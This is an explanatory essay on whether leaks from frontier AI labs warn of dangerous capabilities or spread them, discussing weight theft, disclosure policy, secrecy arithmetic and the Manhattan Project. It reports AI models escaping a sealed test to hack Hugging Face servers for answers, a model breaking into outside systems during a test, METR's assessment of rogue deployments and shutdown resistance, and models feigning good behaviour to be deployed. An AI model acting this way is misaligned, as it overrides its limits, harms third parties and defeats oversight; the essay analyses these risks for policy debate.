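# Do leaky AI labs give early warning of dangerous capabilities, or spread them?

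## What can leak from an AI lab, and what a warning needs

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They usually work with a new model for weeks or months before releasing it, and they never release some models. Before release, outsiders learn about a model from what the company publishes and from leaks. A leak is information that leaves an organisation without its permission, whether by accident, through gossip or deliberately.

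People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether leaky labs are good. A leak can give early warning of a dangerous capability, which is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into networks, helping to make weapons or speeding up AI research until no one can oversee it. A warning is early if it reaches people who can act on it while there is still time to help. But a leak can also spread the capability itself to a rival state or a criminal group, which is called proliferation. People disagree partly because the word "leak" covers both a remark at a party and the theft of an entire model.

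### Why an unreleased model can do harm

Most labs' safety policies centre on testing a model before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares this to crash-testing a car, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. It argues that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, and can do so in three ways before release.

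Someone can steal a trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. RAND, a research organisation, describes the weights as the parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. METR points out that a company can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the file exists.

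Employees can also misuse a model during internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of a public product. Internal models may also have access to training systems, security controls and the weights of other models, so a malicious insider gets a stronger tool than the public has and more sensitive systems to use it on.

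The third danger is that the model acts outside the limits its developers set. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and tried to seal the test environment from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw in software that fetched approved packages, reached the internet, inferred that the AI-hosting company Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that required tests only before public release would not have applied to it.

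It is less clear how much further such behaviour could go. Four labs gave the evaluator METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected agents to become better at preventing a shutdown within months.

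All of this can happen during the public lag, the time between a lab first having a capability and the public learning of it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. Anthropic gave staff access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues, who give both dates, think these periods have generally shortened since GPT-4, but they also expect labs to hold back models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half also expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, while a fifth expected public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues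 that a wide gap between internal and public models is itself a hazard, because capabilities may then advance faster than society can understand them or react.

### One discovery, five kinds of information

Suppose that an invented lab, Ostrey, finds in March that its unreleased model can break into the control software of water-treatment plants.

An Ostrey engineer tells a friend over dinner that the new model "does water plants". The friend learns only that the capability exists. A reporter who hears this can start making calls, and a regulator with the power to question the company knows what to ask. A water utility can do almost nothing with it, because it doesn't know which of its products are at risk, or whether the model succeeds one time in two or one time in ten thousand. A rival lab learns that the capability is possible, which may be useful to it.

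In April someone passes on the test results, and outsiders learn how strong the capability is. The model produced working attacks on 14 of 20 common controllers, with no human help, at about $300 each. Now a national cybersecurity agency can decide whether plants should cut off remote access this week or put better equipment in next year's budget. The agency can also see from the price that an ordinary criminal gang could afford the attacks if it got hold of the model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little risk to the company. One is a broad account of how internal models differ from public ones. They are warier about details such as how much computing power a lab gives its internal models, which could reveal its strategy and push competitors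 to speed up.

In May a test goes wrong and the model enters the controller of a real plant. News of the incident lets the plant's operator search its logs, change its passwords and press the manufacturer for a repair. It also shows that the capability is real. But it reveals only the minimum the model can do, and an announcement without details can leave outsiders unsure how serious the incident was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, several experts said they could not easily judge its severity because OpenAI had not yet said how long the agents ran, whether they worked together or what their instructions were.

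In June an Ostrey researcher takes a job at a competitor and explains how the lab built the model, including which simulated plants it practised on, how the training scored its attempts, and what failed. The competitor can now try to build the same thing, but the water utility gains nothing it can use. A few specialists might take a warning from these details, since they could work out which other labs train in a similar way and would soon have the same capability.

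In July somebody copies the weights. The thief can skip the research and need not understand how Ostrey made the model. According to Delaney and colleagues, a thief can train away the safety measures, use the model to automate AI research, or misuse it on a large scale without the developer's safeguards. A defender would also want the model, to find weaknesses in its own plants before attackers do. But a lab can give defenders access without handing over the weights, as Anthropic did when it let a small group of cybersecurity partners use Mythos Preview.

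The dinner remark, the test results and the news of the break-in are all capability information, meaning facts about what a model can do or has done. The training recipe is method information, which would help someone build another such model. The distinction is imperfect. A report of the May incident that named the flaw in the controller before the manufacturer had repaired it would help attackers, even if it contained nothing about training. Still, most of what a defender needs has come out by May, while someone trying to copy the model gains far more from the leaks in June and July.

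### The routes out, and who is at the other end

| Route | How the information gets out | Who usually hears first |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | Staff talk to friends, housemates and former colleagues | Other people in AI, including rivals' employees |
| Press leak | An insider talks to a reporter, often anonymously | The reporter, then everyone at once |
| Accidental exposure | The company leaves files or an unfinished product open to view | Whoever happens to look |
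| Whistleblowing | An insider discloses danger or wrongdoing to someone expected to act | A regulator, legislator, board member or lawyer |
| Departing staff | People carry what they remember to their next job | The new employer, and sometimes the public |
| Espionage | Someone covertly takes secrets for a rival state or company | That state or company alone |
| Official report | The company discloses on purpose or because a law requires it | Regulators, outside evaluators or the public |

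Official reports are another source of warning, but they are not leaks because the company consents to them. Gossip is probably the hardest route to study. The researchers interviewed about automated AI research said that the pressures against secrecy include insiders leaking milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Both depend on how many people know about the lab's work. AI Futures Notes raises the possibility that a lab will confine its strongest model to a silo within the company. Such compartmentalisation, which gives workers only the information their tasks require, would leave fewer people able to leak or boast.

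Accidental leaks can reveal several kinds of information. According to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, the magazine *Fortune* first reported that the model Mythos existed after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database. Anthropic then exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. The code was of more interest to competitors than to the public.

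The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim noticed it, a route missing from the table. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack and reported it to the police, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff connected the attack to their own tests on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day. No law required it to. Booth explains that the state laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An anonymous OpenAI employee then told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", which the company's first statement had left out. Within eight days, the victim, the company and a leaker had each given the public new information.

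### When information becomes a warning

Information about a danger helps only if it reaches someone able to act, it arrives in time, that person believes it, and it has enough detail to act on. The weeks before the Hugging Face breach show how easily these conditions can go unmet, even inside one company where nobody needed to leak anything.

The first signs came early enough for a warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. That was about six weeks before the models ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines, on 11 July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network and, as Axios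 reports, decided that the test did not need to stop. They seem to have accepted that the activity was real but not that it was serious. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of the message board. A leak to a reporter in June might have forced a second look, or it might also have been dismissed.

If defenders need a month to repair their systems, a warning three weeks before an attack is late, even if it comes well before the official announcement. Somebody inside the lab also has to notice a capability before the public can hear about it, and leaks can shorten only the delay after that. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. Anthropic found this only in August, when it was gathering records to share with METR and came upon a set that its earlier search had missed. If nobody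 at the company knew before then, no employee could have leaked it during those seven months.

Who should be warned depends on the danger. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that if a model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and government officials must be told immediately. The general public can be told later, and perhaps should be. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that whoever finds a dangerous capability report it to a government coordinator, who passes it to "defender" agencies to give them as much time as possible to respond before the news becomes public. METR also wants labs to disclose dangerous capabilities, but says that responsible disclosure need not be immediate, and it grants that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against thieves. A press leak gives defenders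 no head start, because attackers can read it at the same time.

The conditions also conflict with each other. A quick warning is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures, since the models had kept saying that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on, despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. Anyone who acted on the first account would have fixed the test environment and left the model alone. A specific warning can also help attackers, who can use the same details that a utility needs to make repairs. And a source with good access may have to soften what it publishes. METR let companies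 withdraw silently from its 2026 assessment and redact information about themselves, and it acknowledged holding back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings.

### Leaky to whom?

Leakiness is how readily information leaves an organisation without permission. The Ostrey story suggests that it can differ between kinds of information within the same lab. If only the June and July leaks had happened, a competitor would have the recipe and a thief would have the model, but no water utility would have heard anything. Ostrey would be very leaky by most measures of security, yet it would have given no warning. Another lab might guard its weights and training methods closely while its employees talk freely about what the models can do, and the public would hear a good deal from it.

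A criminal case from October 2026 comes close to the first pattern. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced that an OpenAI engineer had been charged with intercepting speech, over a recorder that staff had found behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, whose claims are allegations, meetings in that room frequently covered the company's capabilities, technical progress and proprietary research. Those conversations would have interested a regulator or a reporter as much as a competitor, but a hidden recorder gives them only to the person who collects it.

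## Three views of leaky labs

People take roughly three positions on leaky labs. Some trust that employees who gossip or act on conscience will expose a dangerous capability before it does much harm. Others think the same talk gives the technology to rival states, and they want labs to prevent leaks. A third group wants labs to announce what their models can do but protect the weights and, in most versions of this view, the methods.

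Much of the argument concerns two possible future developments, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and an intelligence explosion. AGI would be an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do most of the research on their successors, so capabilities would leap ahead within months. If one company reaches either first, it matters a great deal whether outsiders find out and who else gets the technology.

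### Leaks protect

The belief that no lab could hide a great leap in capability is easier to find in conversation than in print. The fullest written version comes from an opponent, in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author had met people who reason roughly as follows:

1. A company would need enormous resources to set off an intelligence explosion.
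2. Many of its employees would therefore know that research was speeding up dramatically.
3. AI employees do not take secrecy very seriously, and hundreds of people can rarely keep a secret.
4. So the news would get out.

Anyone who finds this reassuring must also assume that governments or the public would hear the news in time and act on it.

Some of the supporting arguments don't depend on employees talking. Satellites can photograph a giant data centre. Investors want to see progress before they hand over billions. A lab might also need many customers to use its newest model to keep improving it. And progress may be easy to guess from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned of secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). One commenter replied that it would hardly be secret,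 because everyone knew which problems came next, such as longer tasks, better memory and fewer made-up facts, and a lab several months ahead was probably ahead on those.

The claim about staff has considerable support. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers moving constantly between labs, which repeatedly pay to recruit or keep the same small group of people. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. He guessed that working at a frontier lab would teach him about as much as seeing now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave similar answers.

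That short delay supports the argument less than it seems to. Shlegeris says he usually does not get private information about the capabilities of unannounced models. He hears about them quickly because competition makes companies release quickly. If one company pulled far enough ahead to stop worrying about competitors, he expects it would release less and "gossip might dry up". He is also much better connected than a legislator or a hospital director. His information does not always come from the people a safety advocate would hope for, since researchers he knows through AI safety mostly keep to what their employers would approve of, while others sometimes blurt out what sound like important trade secrets.

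A company may also reveal a capability itself because it wants the credit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, stronger than its public one, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The public learned that the model existed without a leak. But a company has much less reason to announce that its model can hack into water plants, because that doesn't bring the prestige of a proof.

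Leaks might also protect people by keeping the labs at a similar level of capability. *A small observation about the AI arms race*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which every leading lab stops publishing and keeps its discoveries secret. Each lab would then have insights that the others lacked. If the labs decided to cooperate when AGI was close, they could pool those insights and suddenly produce a much more capable model. If the insights had leaked along the way, progress would have been smoother and people would have had more time to adjust.

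### How many people can keep a secret?

Simple arithmetic supports the idea that large groups leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all 30 keep it is 74% (0.99³⁰). With a 95% chance each, it falls to 21%, and with 90%, to 4%. Conjecture, an AI company, used this calculation to justify an internal policy on dangerous information, and concluded that it should tell fewer people. A lab that did the same could prevent the leaks that would otherwise give early warning.

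Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, added time to the calculation. He wanted to show that if thousands of people had faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, somebody would have exposed them. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability p of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes took this as the average number of fatal leaks per year, which gives the probability L that the secret is out after t years:

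L(t) = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes published a correction soon afterwards, which matters only when the size of the group changes. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, and got values between about 4 and 245 in a million. At the lowest value, a secret that a few thousand people share comes out within decades, and one that hundreds of thousands share comes out in under five years.

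Those results are enough to cast doubt on conspiracy theories, but an early warning has to come much faster. For a lab with 1,000 employees, the formula gives a chance of exposure within six months of about 10% with Grimes' highest value of p and about 0.2% with his lowest. The formula also caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so even if a million people knew the secret, the chance of exposure within three months could not exceed 22%.

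Over short periods, it makes more sense to multiply the number of people by p and by the time. For a leak to be 90% likely within three months, each of a thousand insiders would need about a 0.9% chance per year of giving the secret away. That is nearly forty times Grimes' highest estimate, but it may still be realistic for an AI lab, where people enjoy talking about their work and the worst penalty for talking at a party is dismissal and a lawsuit. If only 50 people know, each would need about an 18% chance per year. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many people know, which a company can control, and on how freely they talk, which it can influence.

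Some organisations have a lot of influence over that. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, another forum post, points out that spy agencies teach their employees to assume that anyone offering to buy secrets is probably a colleague testing them, so almost nobody takes the money, however large the offer. A lab that trained its staff this way could lower p as well as N. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that a lab could hand much of the work to AI systems, which do not socialise with outsiders.

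The same essay asks what would happen if someone did talk. A researcher might post online that the intelligence explosion has started and that the company's AI can now design biological weapons, but people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they may take this for another. The author thought people would be more likely to believe a claim of actual harm. Commenters replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's outputs, logs of its research or a large batch of internal messages, which made the author slightly more hopeful. Another commenter pointed out that a company could make true leaks less credible by regularly arranging false ones.

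The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. The defenders of leaks therefore have a fair chance of being right, but relying on gossip for warning would be very risky.

### Leaks endanger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for sealing the labs in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He agreed that AI researchers talk too much. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that the companies barely checked their backgrounds, and that a spy could learn a lot by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. He thought the leading labs were giving AGI to the Chinese government through these leaks, which others might see as a safeguard.

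He argued that a lab must protect both its model weights and information about its methods, which he called algorithmic secrets. He thought most people worried about weights, but that methods were the more urgent problem. GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much in 2024, because it would have had one model without knowing how to make the next. But the methods labs were working out then would go into every later model, including the first AGI. Labs therefore had to protect their methods years before they had weights worth a major spying operation.

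Aschenbrenner backed this up with a rough calculation. Better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold a year, or about a hundredfold over four years. He estimated that American labs' secrets could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thought US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. On these figures, a year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out the export controls.

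He also expected the existing approach to stop producing progress, because labs were running short of the internet text they used to train their models. Somebody would have to invent new techniques, such as letting models learn by trial and error or from artificial data. A country without those techniques would be stuck unless it stole them.

Theft of weights becomes the greater danger once a lab has a model that can do AI research by itself. A thief could run thousands of copies and start an intelligence explosion, even if it had been years behind. The victim would lose its lead when it mattered most. Aschenbrenner cared about the lead partly because he wanted the United States to win, and partly because he thought it would give time for safety work. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to work on keeping its systems under control, but with a lead of only one or two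 months it would feel unable to stop at all. He also worried about Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists, who could do great damage with a stolen model without ever catching up.

From this he concluded that only a government could provide enough security. Companies could stop ordinary industrial spies if they tried, and he noted that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But a security expert had told him that even if companies made an all-out effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Getting the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project. He listed what that would involve:

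- data centres cut off from the internet, with guards to match a military base
- researchers working only in rooms built for secret intelligence
- intense vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job
- strict compartmentalisation
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency to break in

He expected companies to object that these security measures would slow them down. A 10% slowdown might seriously handicap a single lab in a race. But if every lab accepted the same burden, America's advantage would still grow at 90% of its former speed, whereas without security America would keep no advantage. He also cited the physicists who withheld their results on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, which he thought showed how much a late decision to keep quiet can matter.

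The calculation depends on labs having valuable secrets to lose, which Shlegeris doubts. He argues that models with downloadable weights are not far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data, so the leading labs probably have few tricks that nobody else knows. He grants that this comparison overstates what the followers know, because many of them train on the leaders' outputs and so catch up without learning the leaders' methods. If he is broadly right, stopping leaks would protect a smaller lead than Aschenbrenner thought. Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, so his prediction can now be checked against the record.

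Sealing a lab also makes warnings less likely to get out. The vetting and silos that keep a training recipe from leaking also keep in the remark about water plants. An employee who faces prison for leaking will think hard before telling a reporter either kind of information.

### Would one guarded project be safer?

One argument for merging the Western labs into a single guarded project is that only a government can protect AGI. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought was much less sure than Aschenbrenner that merging them would improve security.

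A merged project would give thieves fewer separate systems to attack. It could spend more on protection than any single company, and the government would probably give it the best security it had. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world. Rival states would attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also have at least as many employees and buildings as the separate companies had, each a possible way in. Forethought concluded that the weights would be harder to steal but that more people would try harder to steal them, and it could not tell which effect would be larger.

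The answer may depend on the thief. Better defences would keep out most criminals and weaker states, however motivated they were. China has far more resources, and a race would give it an especially strong motive to steal. Forethought therefore considered a single project more likely to slow proliferation in general than to stop China in particular. It also saw no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several companies at once, by helping them or by making strong security a condition of doing business. Its researchers noted, however, that they were not security experts.

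Forethought was equally uncertain about racing. If the United States pooled its computing power and got further ahead, it could use its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own efforts in response, and a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop halfway.

Forethought ended up against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Today each lab has rivals with the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it, but a single project would have no rivals. Its leaders would control the strongest AI systems, work closely with the government and have no commercial reason to share their best models with anyone. They could more easily train in a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency for the AI to serve particular people, and someone could then use the project to stage a coup. Checks and balances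 might prevent this, but Forethought had not seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

Forethought's best guess was that centralising would probably do more harm than good, and it said that no one should be very confident of the opposite. The guess depends partly on its researchers' estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10%. That is lower than many people in the field estimate, and it makes the danger of a small group of humans holding power look worse by comparison. Forethought still sees value in security, and its later report *AI-enabled coups* lists both information security and greater transparency among the ways to prevent a takeover.

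### Disclose capabilities, guard the rest

Kokotajlo shares Forethought's fear of a small group with enormous power, but he starts with the risk that the group will make a mistake. He expected whichever company built AGI first to keep it secret for some months. In 2025 he guessed that the public was typically three to nine months behind the companies. He thought companies would try to lengthen this lag because their leaders would fear a public outcry and more determined competitors, and might privately fear being shut down.

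He did not think leaks would solve the problem. As security improved and AI systems did more of the research, fewer people would know what was going on. The company would also have a strong reason to tell the White House early, because a president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it. If the company had already persuaded the president to help keep the technology from China, the president would be inclined to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

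That would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small number of executives and officials to decide which of their worries to take seriously. They would face questions nobody has had to answer before. The AI might behave well only because it had learned that good behaviour would get it deployed. Engineers might propose a redesign that would make its reasoning easier to read but take months. The model's own research might produce findings awkward for the people in charge. Those people would be in a hurry and would have an interest in believing they had not taken terrible risks.

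Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman system whose goals differed from the intended ones, run by people who believed nothing was wrong with it. Even if they were right, they would have more power than any group in history and would be strongly tempted to keep it.

He had once thought that openness made things worse, because rivals would speed up if a lab announced its progress, and the winner would be whoever cut the most corners on safety or was most willing to use AGI to seize power. By 2025 he had changed his mind, partly because he had come to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so news of a milestone would not make them go much faster. He also expected the Chinese government to learn what was happening through its spies, whether or not the American public knew. He compared this to the atomic bomb project of the Second World War, which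 he said stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He also decided that he had been wrong to treat openness as a single scale from total secrecy to free publication of weights and code, because a lab could tell the public what its systems can do without letting terrorists download them. And he thought he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. His old plan was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now thought that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

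Kokotajlo therefore proposed that once a lab's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, the lab would publish the results of its best internal systems. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, which is a structured argument for why a system does not endanger people, and keep it up to date. Its employees could criticise that argument online without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimated that 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower would then go into checking the systems for dangerous flaws. He accepted that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought company leaders and officials would exaggerate this drawback.

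Commenters on the essay pointed out that even if China's spies learn everything anyway, American companies probably do not spy on one another nearly so well. Those companies would learn something new from published test scores and access to models. One commenter said they could see which research directions worked, use a rival's success to raise money, and train their own models on the rival's outputs. The same commenter said that information would ideally flow from the most reckless companies to the most careful ones. A disclosure policy could do the reverse if the careful companies also have the most to disclose.

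Another participant answered that this was a good reason for a company not to disclose on its own, but a weaker one against a rule for every company. The argument against a rule depends on whether a lab with a comfortable lead would really use it to work on safety. This participant also thought that people in the industry and their investors already knew roughly what was happening, but that the public could not respond because, without a credible source, what they heard was easy to dismiss as hype. If so, the public would learn much more from an official disclosure than competitors would. This is probably the best argument for replacing leaks with announcements, which may contain much the same information but have the company's name on them.

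A different criticism is that informing the public doesn't give it control. One commenter argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI holds the power, whether or not the public is watching, and that no existing process would let humanity as a whole take part in that choice. Kokotajlo's measures would let more people join the discussion, but he admits that the same small group would still make the decisions.

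### How much to disclose

Other people want more limited disclosure. Transformer reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has called for companies to be more transparent about how they manage risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on internal deployment, recommends "selective transparency", in which companies must inform chosen people inside and outside the firm. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies would also provide new test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

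The timing of disclosure matters as much as its contents. Anthropic has proposed a law requiring companies to publish a document about each new model when they deploy it. Such a rule would shorten the public lag only if it counted internal use as deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds the same weakness in existing rules, which mostly apply only once a company releases a system.

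The AI Futures Project has since moved in the other direction. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) describes a treaty under which the United States and China monitor each other's AI work. The preferred version, "total research transparency", would make nearly all code, experiments and methods public at once. Only the weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret. This version would give up guarding methods, which Aschenbrenner considered the most urgent task.

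The plan contains rough estimates that help to explain why. Its writers guessed how much of the progress in AI methods would leak to outsiders under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of progress in methods that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | about 67% |
| Keep research inside a guarded site, but let researchers go home and release edited reports | about 47% |
| Keep researchers on the site and let no information out except to the data centres that run the models | about 14% |

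If these guesses are roughly right, a lab that lets its staff go home at night still loses almost half its methods, because people can carry ideas out in their heads. Real protection would mean confining the researchers. The writers say they are not security experts and would welcome better numbers, so the table is weak evidence. But it does challenge the compromise of announcing capabilities while protecting methods, since protecting methods may be very hard.

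According to the plan, publishing methods would also weaken the motive to race, because a company has less reason to spend billions on a new technique if every competitor will have it the next day. This only works with the treaty in place. Under the treaty, the two governments would also limit how fast companies could develop new methods, leaving fewer for a secret project to pick up. Without those limits, publishing would give new methods to any secret project.

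A METR employee who worked on its report about rogue deployments supported full transparency in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR had to decide in advance what to ask the companies and show how each question related to the risk, and could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints. The employee still called full transparency "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

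### The facts in dispute

Nobody in this debate wants a criminal gang or a hostile state to have the weights of a dangerous model. The disagreement is partly about what to fear most. Aschenbrenner worries chiefly about a rival government with stolen AGI, Forethought about a small group seizing power, and Kokotajlo about both such a seizure and a few people misjudging a system that nobody else can examine. Evidence about leaks will not settle which of these is worst, but each position also depends on factual claims, and there is evidence about those.

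1. **How long do large secrets last?** For leaks to protect anyone, a secret that a few hundred people share must come out within months. If such secrets often last for years, a lab could finish an intelligence explosion before the public heard of it.

2. **Have leaks from AI companies warned people in time?** A record of detailed leaks that came months ahead of official announcements would support those who trust leaks. A record of vague ones that came a week ahead would not.

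3. **Do insiders speak up, and does anyone believe them?** Most employees who see a danger might stay silent, or they might speak and be taken for attention-seekers. Either would weaken the case for relying on them, and would strengthen the case for legal protection and official reports.

4. **Do warnings also arm rivals?** Planned disclosure makes most sense if a lab can announce a capability without helping others to build it. If the bare knowledge that something is possible gives a competitor most of what it needs, Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy extends to capabilities too.

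5. **How do rivals react to news of progress?** Kokotajlo changed his mind because he came to think that they were already going as fast as they could. If they still have speed in reserve, his earlier fear of openness was justified.

6. **Can planned disclosure replace leaks?** Companies decide much of what they report, and they can leave out what embarrasses them. If official channels regularly miss things that leaks have revealed, then sealing the labs would cost the public some warnings even with good disclosure rules in place.

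## How long large secret programmes have stayed hidden

The American atomic bomb project, the Soviet biological weapons programme and a mathematical discovery at a British intelligence agency all stayed secret from the public for years. They differed greatly in size, and also in how they became public. All three belonged to governments, so anyone who talked risked prison, a heavier penalty than most AI staff face. But they are still the best evidence on whether a secret shared by hundreds or thousands of people can last long enough to matter.

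### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and the public learned of it on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

The secret lasted those three years even though people talked. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on the project's official history. From September 1943, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information, and took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling secret material. They also investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage.

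Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the American South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, the form of uranium the project was trying to purify. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless. The congregations had heard about the physics behind the bomb but had no reason to think their government was building one.

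John Raper, a reporter for *The Cleveland Press*, came closer about a year and a half before Hiroshima, when he stumbled on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he published its name and location, described the military guard, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge and hinted at work on explosives. No public debate followed. In June 1943 the director of the wartime Office of Censorship had already asked editors to print nothing about atomic energy. The local commander at Hanford, the project's plutonium works in Washington state, had also promised nearby newspapers the full story later if they stayed quiet.

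Officials pursued even slight hints of the Manhattan Project. When the University of Chicago's student newspaper ran a profile of Arthur Compton, who led the project's work there, two intelligence officers summoned the editor. The editor later thought this preposterous, since anyone who had lunch in the university dining hall could see some of the world's most famous physicists there together.

Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing what it was. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, began asking about the Hanford works. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, telephoned and asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman did not learn what the works were for until he became president in April 1945. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for the bomb,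 and only seven or eight members knew. One of them apparently told a reporter. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, saw them together, took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism.

Some members of Congress resented being kept out. Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, recorded a meeting with three congressmen, one of whom was very upset that the department would not give him any details. Patterson told them that this was the country's most secret and most important project and that leading scientists supported it, but that he did not know its nature himself. He scolded the angry congressman for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. The congressmen could have acted on a warning, because they controlled the money, but Patterson reassured them instead.

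### A physicist notices the silence

Secrecy can give a programme away. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how refugee physicists tried in 1939 to persuade their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium. The Americans refused at first, but in April 1940, with Europe at war, a committee got most of them to hold back sensitive papers. This protected information about methods but left a gap in the journals.

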